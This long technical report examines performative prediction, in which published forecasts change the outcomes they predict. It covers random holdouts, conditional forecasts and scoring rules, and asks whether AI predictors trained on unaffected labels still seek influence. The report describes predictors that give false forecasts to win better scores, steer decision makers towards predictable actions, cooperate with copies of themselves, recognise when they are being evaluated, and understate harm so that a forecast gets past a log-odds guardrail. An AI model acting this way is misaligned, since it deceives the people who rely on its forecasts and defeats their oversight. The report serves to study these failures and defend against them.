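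A random comparison avoids this ambiguity. Holtz and colleagues adapted their pair of experiments from a LinkedIn experiment that tested for interference by comparing two ways of randomising. A health service could withhold scores for randomly chosen patients in some clinics and for every patient in others, assigning the clinics at random. If patients rarely move between clinics and outcome rates differ between the two groups of patients whose scores were withheld, published scores are affecting the withheld cases in the clinics that published some scores.

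Such a test needs about 8,200 cases in each of two equal groups to detect a difference of two percentage points near a rate of 30%, assuming a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If one group consists of whole clinics with 100 patients each, and outcomes within a clinic have a correlation of 0.02, that group needs about 24,400 patients to be as informative. The table gives the numbers of cases needed for the dilution example, where f is 50% and g is 30%, without adjusting for grouping.

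| Exposed share of the holdout | Average label | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 39,200 |
| 10% | 48% | 9,800 |
| 20% | 46% | 2,400 |
| 50% | 40% | 385 |

A test that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. With 8,200 cases in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 1.4 percentage points either way, so developers should report the interval instead of declaring the holdout free of the predictor's influence.

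When an outcome is rare, even a large holdout may be too small to show that someone has seen the withheld predictions. Suppose a health service withholds the pre-eclampsia score for 12,684 women, the holdout size that Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated, and compares one half of them with the other. The test could reliably detect a difference of about 0.75 percentage points, but they estimate that showing the score lowers the risk by only 0.32 points. The comparison would therefore probably miss the effect even if every doctor in one half had secretly read the scores. At 20 withheld labels a month, the forecasting site would need 68 years to collect two groups of 8,200, so it has to rely on audits of its assignments and searches for duplicate questions.

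## What to do when predictions cannot be withheld

A random holdout needs many separate cases, and some forecasts concern only one. A country has one inflation rate, so a central bank that published a forecast every quarter and withheld 5% of them at random would get one unaffected label every five years on average. Elections happen even less often. Other settings have many cases, but the law or public safety rules out withholding any predictions, as it might with flood warnings. Developers then have to work with labels that the predictions may have influenced, and every method for doing so relies on an assumption in place of random selection.

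### Working back from the recorded action

If the log records what people did about each forecast, developers can estimate what would have happened without any action by comparing cases where people acted with similar cases where they didn't. Suppose a river agency warns 1,000 streets, each of which has a 40% chance of flooding if nobody responds. The council sends pumps to 500 of them, which cuts their chance to 10%. The other 500 flood at a rate of 40%, so developers can estimate the risk without a response correctly without withholding any warnings.

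Now suppose that residents in half of the other streets lay sandbags, which work as well as pumps, and nobody records it.

| What people did | What the log shows | Streets | Floods | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council sent pumps | Pumps | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Residents laid sandbags | No action | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| Nothing | No action | 250 | 100 | 40% |

The log lists 500 streets as "no action", and 125 of them flooded, so the estimate falls to 25%. If the developers assume that at most half of these streets had sandbags, and that sandbags work no better than pumps, they can conclude only that the true risk is between 25% and 40%.

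Even with complete records, the estimate can fail for the same reasons as the aspirin formula. The council may choose streets for unrecorded reasons, or every similar street may get pumps, leaving none to compare. For an inflation forecast, the similar cases are other years or countries, which differ in much more than what the central bank did.

Developers who can't tell what each response achieved may still know how many people responded, and can then use the earlier error limit from Rodemann and colleagues. The limit has a sampling part, which shrinks as the sample grows, and a response part proportional to (m/n)^(1/p). Here m is the number of cases, out of n, that changed in response to predictions, and p ≥ 1 depends on the measure of distance between datasets. With a fixed number of retraining rounds, the limit shrinks to zero only if m/n does. If people react strongly, it can also grow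 exponentially with the number of rounds. The proof assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data, which isn't true in the country road example, where drivers' behaviour changes abruptly at a forecast of 50%.

An illustration with German labour records shows how loose the limit can be. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 (3%) changed in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. Treating those changes as responses to a model's predictions, Rodemann and colleagues calculate that the retrained model's error in the wider population exceeds its error on the sample by at most about 0.3, with 95% confidence. The response part accounts for 0.29 of this. The unit is logarithmic loss, on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.69, so even a 3% response leaves a lot of room for error. A real application would need records of past predictions, which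 they say are usually unavailable. (An exposure log would provide them.)

They also find that the model fitted before anyone responded has the tightest limit. This favours never updating the model, but their analysis leaves out the ordinary drift that makes a model perform so poorly when it is never updated.

### One forecast for each possible response

A predictor can instead state what will happen under each response and let its readers choose. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives the example of an event, such as a surge in Covid-19 cases, that has an 80% chance if officials do nothing and a 25% chance if they intervene. Officials intervene whenever the forecast is above 50%, so no single published number is right. The forecast "80% without intervention, 25% with it" is right whatever the officials do.

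Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work out when such conditional forecasts escape their own influence. Let F be the forecast, A the action and Y the outcome. The action separates the forecast from the outcome if, once we know the action, the forecast makes no further difference:

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

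Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when A separates F from Y. Without separation, one may still exist, as the fixed points of the petrol forecast do.

Separation fails if the forecast also affects the outcome through something other than the variable it is conditioned on. For example, an election forecast conditional on turnout can still influence the result if it persuades some people to switch to the likely winner. The forecaster could also condition on vote switching, but each added variable brings the condition closer to the election result itself and makes the forecast less useful.

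It also fails if something unrecorded affects both the action and the outcome. Suppose the officials also act on confidential hospital reports. If they intervene despite a reassuring forecast, the reports were probably alarming, so the chance of a surge given intervention still depends on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that separation may be hard to justify in practice. They mention another approach from Covid-19 forecasting, forecasting over periods too short for new public health measures to have much effect.

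When separation holds, exposed labels are good training data. Boeken and colleagues prove that, in this case, one round of retraining on outcomes the old model influenced gives a correct conditional forecast, and that further rounds don't change it. They assume that the model is flexible enough to represent the truth and that every action has some chance of being taken, whatever the forecast. The earlier ECMO example violates the second assumption, because no transplant patient received ECMO.

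### Why a lone predictor can gain from a false forecast

A conditional forecast can still influence which action people choose. In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed how a predictor could exploit this. Their example can be applied to a central bank with two plans for bringing inflation to its target. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 25% chance, and the bank adopts whichever plan has the higher forecast. Only the adopted plan has an outcome, so only its forecast can be scored.

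If the predictor is honest, the bank adopts plan A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the predictor gives 20% for plan A and 25% for plan B, the bank adopts plan B, and the expected score improves to 0.1875. The false forecast halves the bank's chance of success. A check against outcomes wouldn't reveal this, because the false number is about a plan that nobody tried, and the forecast for plan B is accurate. (Othman and Sandholm used a logarithmic score; the version with the Brier score comes from Boeken and colleagues.)

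Hudson gives a medical example with higher stakes. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying, which extra care reduces to 20%. If a predictor puts the risk of death at 90% without extra care and slightly higher with it, the care looks useless. If staff then withhold the care, the predictor's expected Brier score is 0.09, which is better than the 0.16 it would get if it had predicted accurately and staff had provided the care.

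Even the forecast for the chosen action can be false. Suppose the true chance under plan B is 25%, and the bank adopts plan B only if the forecast for it is at least 40%. An honest predictor gets an expected Brier score of 0.25, because the bank adopts plan A. A predictor that forecasts 40% for plan B gets 0.21, a better score, since lower is better. Boeken uses the same numbers to illustrate an impossibility theorem.

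For the theorem, let S(F, P) be the expected score of forecast F when the true probability is P, with higher scores better. It applies to any scoring rule for which there are probabilities P0 and P1 and a wrong forecast F such that

S(P0, P0) < S(F, P1) < S(P1, P1).

A wrong forecast about an easy event can score better than an honest forecast about a hard one. With the Brier score's sign reversed so that higher is better, the bank's numbers are −0.25 < −0.21 < −0.1875. Boeken and colleagues prove that no such rule works for every way in which forecasts might affect decisions, even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. For some decision rules, the best-scoring forecast is wrong about the action people take. Occasionally choosing at random doesn't solve this by itself, because the theorem also covers decision makers who give every action some chance of being chosen.

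They offer two ways round the theorem. The first **pays the predictor for good results**. If the bank always adopts the plan that looks best, the predictor's score can be the bank's own utility plus a small reward for accuracy:

score = U + Δ × S′.

Here U is 1 if inflation hits the target and 0 if it doesn't, and S′ is an ordinary proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score. Δ must be smaller than the gap in expected utility between any two plans, so that accuracy can never outweigh choosing the better plan. The gap in this example is 0.25, so let Δ be 0.2. The honest forecast then scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 on average, and the false one that leads to plan B scores 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 ≈ 0.41.

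This solves the bank's problem by giving the predictor a stake in the outcome, which violates LawZero's consequence invariance. Hudson adds that people often can't specify their utility function, and that the method can fail if outcomes change what the decision maker wants or is able to report. A predictor that is rewarded more when officials say they are satisfied could gain by influencing what they say.

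The second way **removes the reward for easy events**. If the true probability is p, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second is the uncertainty in the event itself. Steering people towards predictable actions lowers only the second term, so a score based on the first alone gives no reason to do it. Nobody knows p, but Boeken and colleagues show that developers can estimate the first term without bias from at least two cases with the same forecast and action:

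(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1),

where p̂ is the share of the n cases in which the event happened. With two cases, a true probability of 25% and an honest forecast of 25%, the result is 0.5625 if both events happen, 0.0625 if neither does and −0.1875 if one does. Their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is exactly zero.

Under this score, the false forecast that leads to plan B now scores the same as the honest one, because its only error concerns the unused plan. Fixed points also tie with one another. In the earlier bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all have an expected score of zero, so the predictor has no reason to prefer or avoid one that ruins the bank. The method also can't help with a single election or a single inflation rate, because neither provides the second case it needs.

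### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson keeps ordinary proper scores but uses at least two predictors. Each predictor's final score is its own accuracy minus the others' average accuracy, so with two predictors, whatever one gains the other loses. For each plan, the bank considers only the more favourable forecast. The table shows the expected results when both predictors give 25% for plan B.

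| First predictor on plan A | Second predictor on plan A | Plan adopted | Brier scores | First predictor's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | A | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | A | 0.34 and 0.25 | −0.09 |
| 20% | 20% | B | 0.1875 and 0.1875 | 0 |

In the last row, the predictors together steer the bank to the more predictable plan. Both become equally more accurate, so neither gains on the other. Either could then gain 0.09 by giving the honest 50%, so the false forecasts don't last. Hudson proves that whenever no predictor can do better by changing its own forecasts, the decision maker takes the best action and every forecast for that action is honest. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores of this form can guarantee this, so we shouldn't expect honesty about actions to appear by accident.

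The incentive is weaker for the plan that the bank rejects. Both predictors could give 10% for plan B without losing anything.

The theorem assumes that every predictor has access to the true probabilities. Hudson shows that averaging two forecasts is enough when the predictors are equally well informed. Suppose instead that the second predictor has no information and always gives 50%, and that the bank averages the two forecasts. If the first predictor is honest, plan A has the higher average and the final score is zero. If it gives 20% for plan A, the averages are 35% for plan A and 37.5% for plan B, so the bank adopts plan B. The first predictor then outscores the second by 0.0625, the same amount the lone predictor gained.

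*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar problem in a market that pays each expert for how much they improve on the previous forecast. A company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one third. If she reports this, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and she earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast.

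One remedy is to pair a model with a copy of itself, as Hudson did in small training experiments, since copies know the same things. But when both copies give the same answer, they always score zero. A copy that expects the other to answer as it does therefore neither gains nor loses by giving a false forecast.

Competition between predictors makes it practical to describe actions in detail. Hudson imagines a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not dishes, which leaves the predictor free to influence what he orders. He can prevent this by listing every dish at every restaurant, but the list would be very long. To choose from it, he can split the list in half, ask for forecasts about the result of continuing with each half, and repeat with the better one. This takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

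### Randomising the action

The decision maker can also publish every forecast and leave part of the decision to chance. Chen and colleagues prove that a lone predictor has a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if every action has a non-zero chance of being taken. The decision maker therefore sometimes has to take an action that looks worse.

The bank must also divide each score by the probability of the action it took. Suppose it adopts the plan with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time. Without the division, the honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.247, and the false one, with 20% for plan A, has 0.195. Lower is better, so the false forecast still scores better. With the division, each plan counts equally whichever one the bank favours, and the expected totals are 0.4375 for the honest forecast and 0.5275 for the false one.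 The bank has to know the probabilities to make this correction. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether estimated probabilities could preserve the incentive to forecast honestly.

Choosing actions at random also removes the bias from unrecorded reasons, but rarely chosen actions produce few labels. To estimate a plan's chance of success with a standard error of 5 percentage points, developers need about 100 outcomes when that chance is near 50%. If the bank adopts the plan 5% of the time, collecting them takes 2,000 decisions, or 250 years at eight decisions a year. If it adopts the plan once in a thousand times, collecting them takes 100,000 decisions. Outcomes of rarely chosen actions also have very large weights, so a single one can change the estimate substantially, as with Stripe's payments.

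A decision maker should not take a disastrous action to keep a predictor honest. Hudson shows that with competing, equally informed predictors, the decision maker can limit randomisation to actions that would be acceptable if the true probabilities were known. The forecasts for those actions are then honest, and the other actions never have to be tried. For example, an intensive care unit could choose at random between two reasonable treatments without leaving any patient untreated.

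### The options compared

Only the methods in the first two rows of the table estimate f, the chance of the outcome when nobody reads the forecast, without modeling what people did. Most of the others are for questions about actions, which makes them useful to a reader who is choosing between actions.

| Option | What it identifies | Incentive that remains | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance rule | f for the admitted cases | None, if the labels really are unaffected | Old outcomes, or recent ones with a complete exposure log |
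| Random holdout | f for everyone in the draw | None, if the predictor can't recognise withheld cases and there is no interference | Many withheld cases |
| Adjusting for recorded actions | The outcome without the action | To steer people towards predictable outcomes | Every action, every shared cause, and similar cases without the action |
| Limit from the response rate | A maximum error, not an outcome | Unchanged | The share of cases that responded |
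| Conditional forecast with an ordinary score | The outcome under each action people take | To steer people towards predictable actions | A recorded action that separates forecast from outcome |
| The same with a utility score | The best action and its outcome | To bring about what the decision maker rewards | A known utility function and a minimum gap between actions |
| The same with estimated error only | The outcome under each action people take | None to steer, but none to be honest about unused actions | At least two cases per forecast and action |
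| Zero-sum competition | The best action and its outcome | To steer, if one predictor knows more than another | Two or more equally informed predictors |
| Randomised action | The outcome under every action in the draw | None, if scores are divided by the true probabilities | Many decisions, in inverse proportion to the rarest action's probability |

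## Whether unaffected labels stop a predictor from seeking influence

A provenance rule or a random holdout can remove the training incentive for a predictor to seek influence. But a model can learn behavior that its training never rewarded, so the predictor might still seek influence once people read its forecasts.

The earlier treatment example shows what unaffected labels do secure. If doctors who see a score q treat that share of patients, the outcome rate is g = 0.5 − 0.4q. The expected Brier score of the forecast is g − 2gq + q², and its slope as q changes is

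2(q − g) + g′(1 − 2q).

The first term pulls the forecast towards the outcome rate. The second is the reward for influence, since g′ is how much the outcome rate moves per unit change in the forecast. At the accurate forecast of 35.7%, the first term is zero and the second is −0.11, so a slightly higher forecast gets a better (lower) score, which is why the best-scoring forecast is 38.9%. If nobody sees the forecast, the outcome rate is f whatever the forecast is, so g′ is zero and only the first term remains.

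Ordinary gradient training leaves out the second term even on exposed labels, but comparing whole models by their recorded scores reintroduces it. With unaffected labels, the term is absent in both cases. As long as the developers score each forecast only on its own outcome, no update rewards a prediction for what it caused.

### Different predictors that fit the same labels

The main objection is that such training does not determine how the predictor will behave in the cases that matter. Rubi and Johannes point out that several kinds of predictor fit the records from before deployment equally well. The table shows three things a predictor might have learned from those records in the treatment example.

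| What the predictor has learned to give | Forecast for a past case | Forecast that doctors will read |
|---|---|---|
| The chance if nobody sees the forecast | 50% | 50% |
| The chance that will be right once doctors have read it | 50% | 35.7% |
| The forecast with the best expected score | 50% | 38.9% |

All three predictors have the same training error, but only the one that gives 38.9% is seeking influence. The difference is small here, but it can be larger. In the earlier bank-run example, the chance of a run is 20% if nobody sees a forecast, but publishing a forecast of 90% would cause one. A predictor that picks the best-scoring forecast would therefore publish 90%. Rubi and Johannes worry about a much worse case, since the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead.

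A random holdout can distinguish these predictors. One that gave 38.9% for withheld patients would have an expected Brier score 0.012 worse than one that gave 50%, so training would correct the error.

This protection has two gaps. The predictor may be able to recognise withheld cases, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. Some kinds of question may also never come up in the holdout. With a 1% withholding rate, a kind of question that people ask 20 times has an 82% chance of never being withheld. Questions whose answers could start a bank run are probably rare, so the predictor's behaviour on them may depend mostly on what it learned from other questions.

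There is some reason to expect that training will produce a predictor that doesn't choose forecasts by their score. Rubi and Johannes argue that a truthful predictor and a score maximiser both have to estimate the probabilities, but the score maximiser needs a further calculation to decide what to report. On unaffected labels, that calculation never improves the score, so training may well produce the simpler habit of reporting the estimate. Suppose publishing "80%" makes an event 80% likely and publishing "30%" makes it 30% likely. A score maximiser would publish 80%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.16 instead of 0.21. Both forecasts would be accurate, so truthfulness doesn't favour either one, and something else has to determine which a truthful predictor publishes.

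This argument supports 35.7% over 38.9% in the table, but not 50% over 35.7%. "What will happen" may even be simpler to learn than "what would happen if nobody read this". Rubi and Johannes think a "consequence-blind" predictor, one that is blind to all its effects on the world, is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to make it more likely.

A predictor could also forecast the withheld outcome without being consequence-blind. Rubi and Johannes compare such a predictor to someone asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. He knows the fight is fictional, but he may still choose his answer to impress his friends. Similarly, a predictor could correctly interpret its question as being about a world where nobody reads the forecast, and still choose its answer for the effect on real readers.

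A predictor that didn't know people read its forecasts would be safer in this respect. But Rubi and Johannes note that facts are hard to remove reliably from a model, and that a model might work out its own existence from as little as the fact that machines can make predictions.

### Goals that span several questions

A predictor is myopic here if it chooses each forecast only for its accuracy on that question. Rubi and Johannes describe two non-myopic goals that also fit the training data. One is to maximise total accuracy over all the questions the predictor will ever answer, and the other is to minimise total error. Both lead to ordinary good forecasts when the answers don't affect which questions come next.

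Maximising total accuracy and minimising total error lead to opposite behaviour when a predictor's answers affect how many questions it is asked. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 20%, and a forecast of 60% would leave that chance unchanged but prompt worried users to ask ten easy follow-up questions. The false forecast worsens the expected Brier score on the first question from 0.16 to 0.32. If accuracy is 1 minus the Brier score, and each follow-up has an expected accuracy of 0.9, a predictor that maximises total accuracy loses 0.16 on the first question and gains 9 from the follow-ups. Each follow-up also adds 0.1 to total error, so a predictor that minimises total error might instead give a falsely reassuring forecast to keep users from asking.

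Both predictors influence which questions people ask. They can do this without affecting the outcome of any question, so the labels can all be unaffected. Having a predictor forecast what would happen if its answer were withheld doesn't prevent this either. As Rubi and Johannes point out, the predictor can distort its answer about that world to get the questions it prefers in the real one.

In supervised learning, the error on one question changes the model only through the forecast for that question. In reinforcement learning, however, developers often add up the rewards from a whole session and credit the total to every answer in it. Suppose a session begins with a published answer and continues with ten withheld ones. All ten labels may be unaffected, but if the published answer led users to ask easier questions, that answer gets credit for the higher total. To keep the guarantee from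 unaffected labels, developers therefore have to score every question separately.

Scoring each question separately removes the reward for pursuing a goal that spans questions, but a predictor could still learn such a goal. Rubi and Johannes think that myopia, the absence of such goals, is at least plausibly the default result of many training procedures, but say that current methods can neither guarantee it nor check for it. They think myopia is probably necessary for safety and perhaps close to sufficient, depending on how dangerous self-fulfilling forecasts are.

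Bengio and colleagues add a practical restriction by making their predictor stateless, meaning it keeps no memory from one query to the next. This makes it harder to carry out plans that depend on remembering earlier answers.

Memory also matters if a system both forecasts and acts. Suppose a port uses one AI system to forecast delays and schedule the cranes. The staff never see a withheld forecast, but the system might remember it. Rubi and Johannes distinguish a predictor whose goal is for its forecast to be accurate when it gives it from one whose goal is for the forecast to prove accurate in the end. The second kind could schedule the cranes to cause the delay it forecast, and the label would then be affected even though the staff never saw the forecast.

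### Reasoning about copies

Copies of a predictor can cooperate without memory. In the example from the section on interference, two copies each forecast a bank run because each expects the other to answer as it does. The same reasoning can undo the benefit of myopia.

Suppose ten copies of a predictor each answer one question about the same bank before any of the outcomes are known. An alarming answer worsens a copy's own expected score by 0.05 but improves each of the other nine scores by 0.01, because it makes the bank's future more certain. A copy that takes the other answers as given would only lose 0.05, so it answers honestly. A copy that expects all ten to answer alike would lose 0.05 from its own alarming answer but gain 0.09 from the other nine. It therefore gives the alarming answer for a net gain of 0.04, even though it maximizes only the score on its own question.

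Rubi and Johannes point out that a clever acausal predictor, which expects similar predictors to answer as it does, would give the same forecasts on every training case as one that takes the other predictors' answers as given. Developers therefore can't tell from low training error which kind they have.

Withholding all ten answers together would remove the gain in the training cases, but it would not show what the copies do when people read all ten.

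### Self-fulfilling forecasts without any intent to steer

A predictor can also publish a harmful self-fulfilling forecast without preferring the forecast's effects. Treutlein and Hudson (the Johannes and Rubi of the earlier post) analyse a predictor that adjusts its forecast to match its beliefs about the world but never tries to change the world to match its forecast. They describe this as a stop-gradient in front of the predictor's model of the world. Training on historical data could produce such a predictor, because trying to change outcomes gives no advantage on that data.

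They treat its reasoning as a game between two parts of the predictor. One part picks a forecast that fits the current belief about the outcome, and the other updates the belief to allow for people reading that forecast. The two parts can settle only at a fixed point. With the Brier score, a small step in this process is

new q = q + 2α(g(q) − q),

where α is the step size and g(q) is the chance of the event after people have read the forecast q. Treutlein and Hudson prove that these steps converge to a fixed point from nearby if the step size is small enough and the slope of g at that point is less than 1.

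In the newspaper example from the first section, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% for a bank run are all accurate once published. Suppose the chance of a run changes smoothly with the published forecast, and is higher than the forecast between 60% and 90% but lower between 10% and 60%. A predictor whose first guess is 65% will then revise it up to 90%, while one whose first guess is 55% will revise it down to 10%. An accident such as the wording of the question could therefore affect whether the bank survives, by changing the first guess.

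A score maximiser would also publish 10% or 90%, so nobody could tell from the number which kind of predictor produced it. The two kinds can be told apart in the treatment example, where a predictor with a stop-gradient settles on 35.7% and a score maximiser publishes 38.9%.

Treutlein and Hudson prefer the stop-gradient because the predictor then outputs its actual estimate and does not optimise its choice among fixed points for a goal of its own. They still consider it safest for a predictor to forecast only things it cannot influence. Otherwise its safety depends on there being a single safe fixed point, or on most of the fixed points being safe.

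Rubi and Johannes suggest that fixed points will usually look good to the people who read the forecast. If a forecast said an action would end badly for them, they wouldn't take it, and the forecast would be wrong. But this argument fails for a forecast of a bank run. Each customer who believes the forecast is better off withdrawing money early, although all of them would be better off if nobody did.

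### The argument that dangerous predictors are rare

Bengio and colleagues accept that training might accidentally produce a predictor with a hidden goal. They argue that this is very unlikely if harm is hard to cause and training doesn't favour predictors that cause it.

In their design, the scaffold chooses among fixed points. For the petrol forecast, it asks the predictor separately how likely a shortage would be if the published forecast were 20% and if it were 80%. To steer people, the predictor would have to answer one of these questions falsely or mislead the safety check that follows.

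That check, the guardrail, uses the predictor's estimates of how likely a specified harm is if the system releases the forecast and if it withholds it. It compares the two in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and blocks the forecast if release increases the log-odds by at least a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and the harm has a 1% chance if the system withholds the forecast and a 5% chance if it releases it. The increase is 1.65, so the guardrail blocks the forecast. If the predictor falsely gave 1.5% instead of 5%, the increase would be 0.41 and the guardrail would let the forecast through.

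Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its whole deployment behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit, compared with refusing every question. They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training error and prove that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under random initialisation. Training can multiply the dangerous share within a band by at most C_bad. If R_shell is one in ten million and C_bad is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. If C_bad is ten million, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

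Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C_bad times the initial share, which is at most R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives the result. The proof assumes only that a finite C_bad exists for all bands and training steps, and that training never reaches a set of predictors that had no chance of appearing at the start. It is harder to show that the product of C_bad and R_shell is small. Bengio and colleagues support this with informal arguments and say that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

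They argue that R_shell is small because a serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where severely harming 100 users might require 100 false safety judgements per user. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

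The weak point of the example is its assumption that the errors are independent, because a single goal could cause all 10,000. If one predictor in a million had learned such a goal, the share would be at least 10^−6, however many errors the plan required. Bengio and colleagues concede a related problem in their appendix, which is that their estimate of rarity can break down if the harmful errors lie in directions in which predictors vary widely with little change in training error.

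They reply that a predictor with a hidden goal would still have to give false answers to questions about harm, and they require training to include enough of those questions for false answers to raise the error. This helps most when the questions constrain one another. Suppose the harm is a bank run, with a 20% chance if the system publishes nothing. To publish a forecast of 90%, the predictor must put the chance of a run, given that forecast is published, at 90%. It cannot do that and also pass a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5, which requires it to put the same chance below about 29%.

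The argument is much weaker for a harm that one false answer could cause. If the specified harm were mass unemployment after a bank run, the predictor might need to understate only that risk. At the same illustrative error rate, one predictor in 100 would do so. Bengio and colleagues limit their claim to harms that need many errors or very large ones, so it does not cover every convenient forecast.

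### Why training might not select for them

The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence invariance. Under this requirement, training can favour dangerous predictors only through an accidental link between danger and something else that training responds to, such as accuracy. In Bengio and colleagues' formal statement, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike under any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the initial probabilities unchanged.

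One example is a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore self-fulfilling, and a predictor could steer the number towards any value. Swapping up and down turns −3 into 3, so a predictor that is invariant to the swap and gives a 75% chance of moving up from −3 must give a 75% chance of moving down from 3. It therefore cannot push the number towards 5 from both −3 and 3.

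Bengio and colleagues note that a predictor that meets the mirror condition could still push the number towards zero, since swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. The condition also allows a predictor to push the number away from zero, by giving a 75% chance of moving up from every positive number and down from every negative one. Those forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.1875, which is better than the 0.25 for forecasts of 50%. So the condition rules out a preference for a particular destination but still allows a preference for predictability, which is the kind of influence seeking that accuracy scores encourage.

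The formal requirement also applies to the training process, not to each predictor it produces. Training could treat "steer towards 5" and "steer towards −5" alike and still often produce predictors that do one or the other, so the argument for safety still requires predictors that steer to be rare in the first place.

The bound measures danger using the ideal honest predictor's probabilities, given the available data, so it offers no protection against a hazard that the data don't reveal. It also depends on the guardrail being adequate when the honest predictor runs it, because many releases that each add an acceptable risk could together add too much.

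The bound covers only one predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether several safe predictors remain safe when they interact. Suppose the limit is an increase of 0.1 in log-odds and two predictors each add 0.08. Neither is dangerous by the definition, but together they could exceed the limit. The risk also grows with the number of training runs. If each of 1,000 independent runs had a one in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous predictor, the chance of getting at least one would be about 10%.

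Researchers could disprove the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training errors. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for such predictors but acknowledge that finding none would not be enough to certify the claim.

### Selection between learners

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) is an early demonstration that selection can produce influence seeking. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system changes the data it will later receive. In the paper's simple tests, a learner can take a reward now or give up some of it to improve its situation in the next round. A learner designed to consider only the current round should take the reward now.

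Some learners failed the test when the experimenters added population-based training, which runs many learners and repeatedly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Suppose a learner that makes the sacrifice loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. No single update rewards the sacrifice, but a learner that makes it every round averages half a point more than one that never does, so the selection step keeps that learner. In a simulated recommendation system, strong learners trained this way also improved their performance by changing the users.

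Treutlein and Hudson describe a forecasting version. Suppose developers search for the best learning method by comparing accumulated scores over long trials in which people read the forecasts. Even if each method treats outcomes as fixed, the search will favor one that influences them. Requirement 3.36 forbids this kind of selection.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike proposed swapping environments as a remedy. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment after every round, so another learner benefits from any sacrifice it makes. The earlier example of small firms shows how this could work for predictors. Version B's forecasts of 55% made lenders refuse credit, and the failures that followed gave it a better live score than version A, which forecast 50%. If the developers judge each version on the firms whose lenders read the other's forecasts, version A, the accurate one, wins with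 a score of 0.2500 against B's 0.2525.

Swapping works less well when several versions have the same fault. Suppose the developers compare ten versions, two faulty ones that forecast 55% and eight accurate ones that forecast 50%, and judge each on the firms of the other nine. For each faulty version, one of those nine groups belongs to the other faulty version and has a 90% failure rate, which raises the average rate to 54.4%. The faulty versions then score 0.2481 and beat the accurate ones, because each gains from the other's influence, though not from its own. Comparing the versions on withheld cases avoids this problem too, if there is no interference.

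### Hudson's experiment

Hudson tested whether training can remove influence seeking after a model has learned it. In the simulation, a decision maker chooses among eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes. Eight other variables describe the situation, and a randomly initialised neural network sets the true outcome probabilities. The decision maker has randomly generated preferences and usually picks actions with a high expected value according to the model's forecasts.

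The experiment did not wait for influence seeking to emerge. Hudson built it in by letting the gradient run through the effect of the forecasts on the decision. If D_a is the probability that the decision maker picks action a, and ℓ_a is the expected error of the forecast for that action, the model's expected error is the sum of D_a × ℓ_a. Its gradient has two parts:

Σ D_a ∇ℓ_a + Σ ℓ_a ∇D_a.

The first part makes the forecasts more accurate. The second changes the forecasts so that the decision maker picks actions whose outcomes are easier to predict.

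Models trained this way became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker chose. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself because once the forecast for an action was bad, the model could reduce its error by keeping the decision maker from choosing that action, and correcting the forecast would have made the decision maker more likely to choose it.

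In a second experiment, Hudson took a model that had already learned this behaviour and compared three ways of training it out:

- removing the part of the gradient that runs through the decision, which Hudson likens to training only on historical data;
- zero-sum training against a copy that makes identical forecasts;
- zero-sum training with two different forecasts from the same model, produced by randomly switching off parts of the network.

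Removing the influence part of the gradient reduced the behaviour, and competition with an identical copy had almost the same effect. This is because zero-sum training subtracts the copy's error from ℓ_a. If the two are equal, the second sum in the formula is zero and only the part of the gradient that improves accuracy remains.

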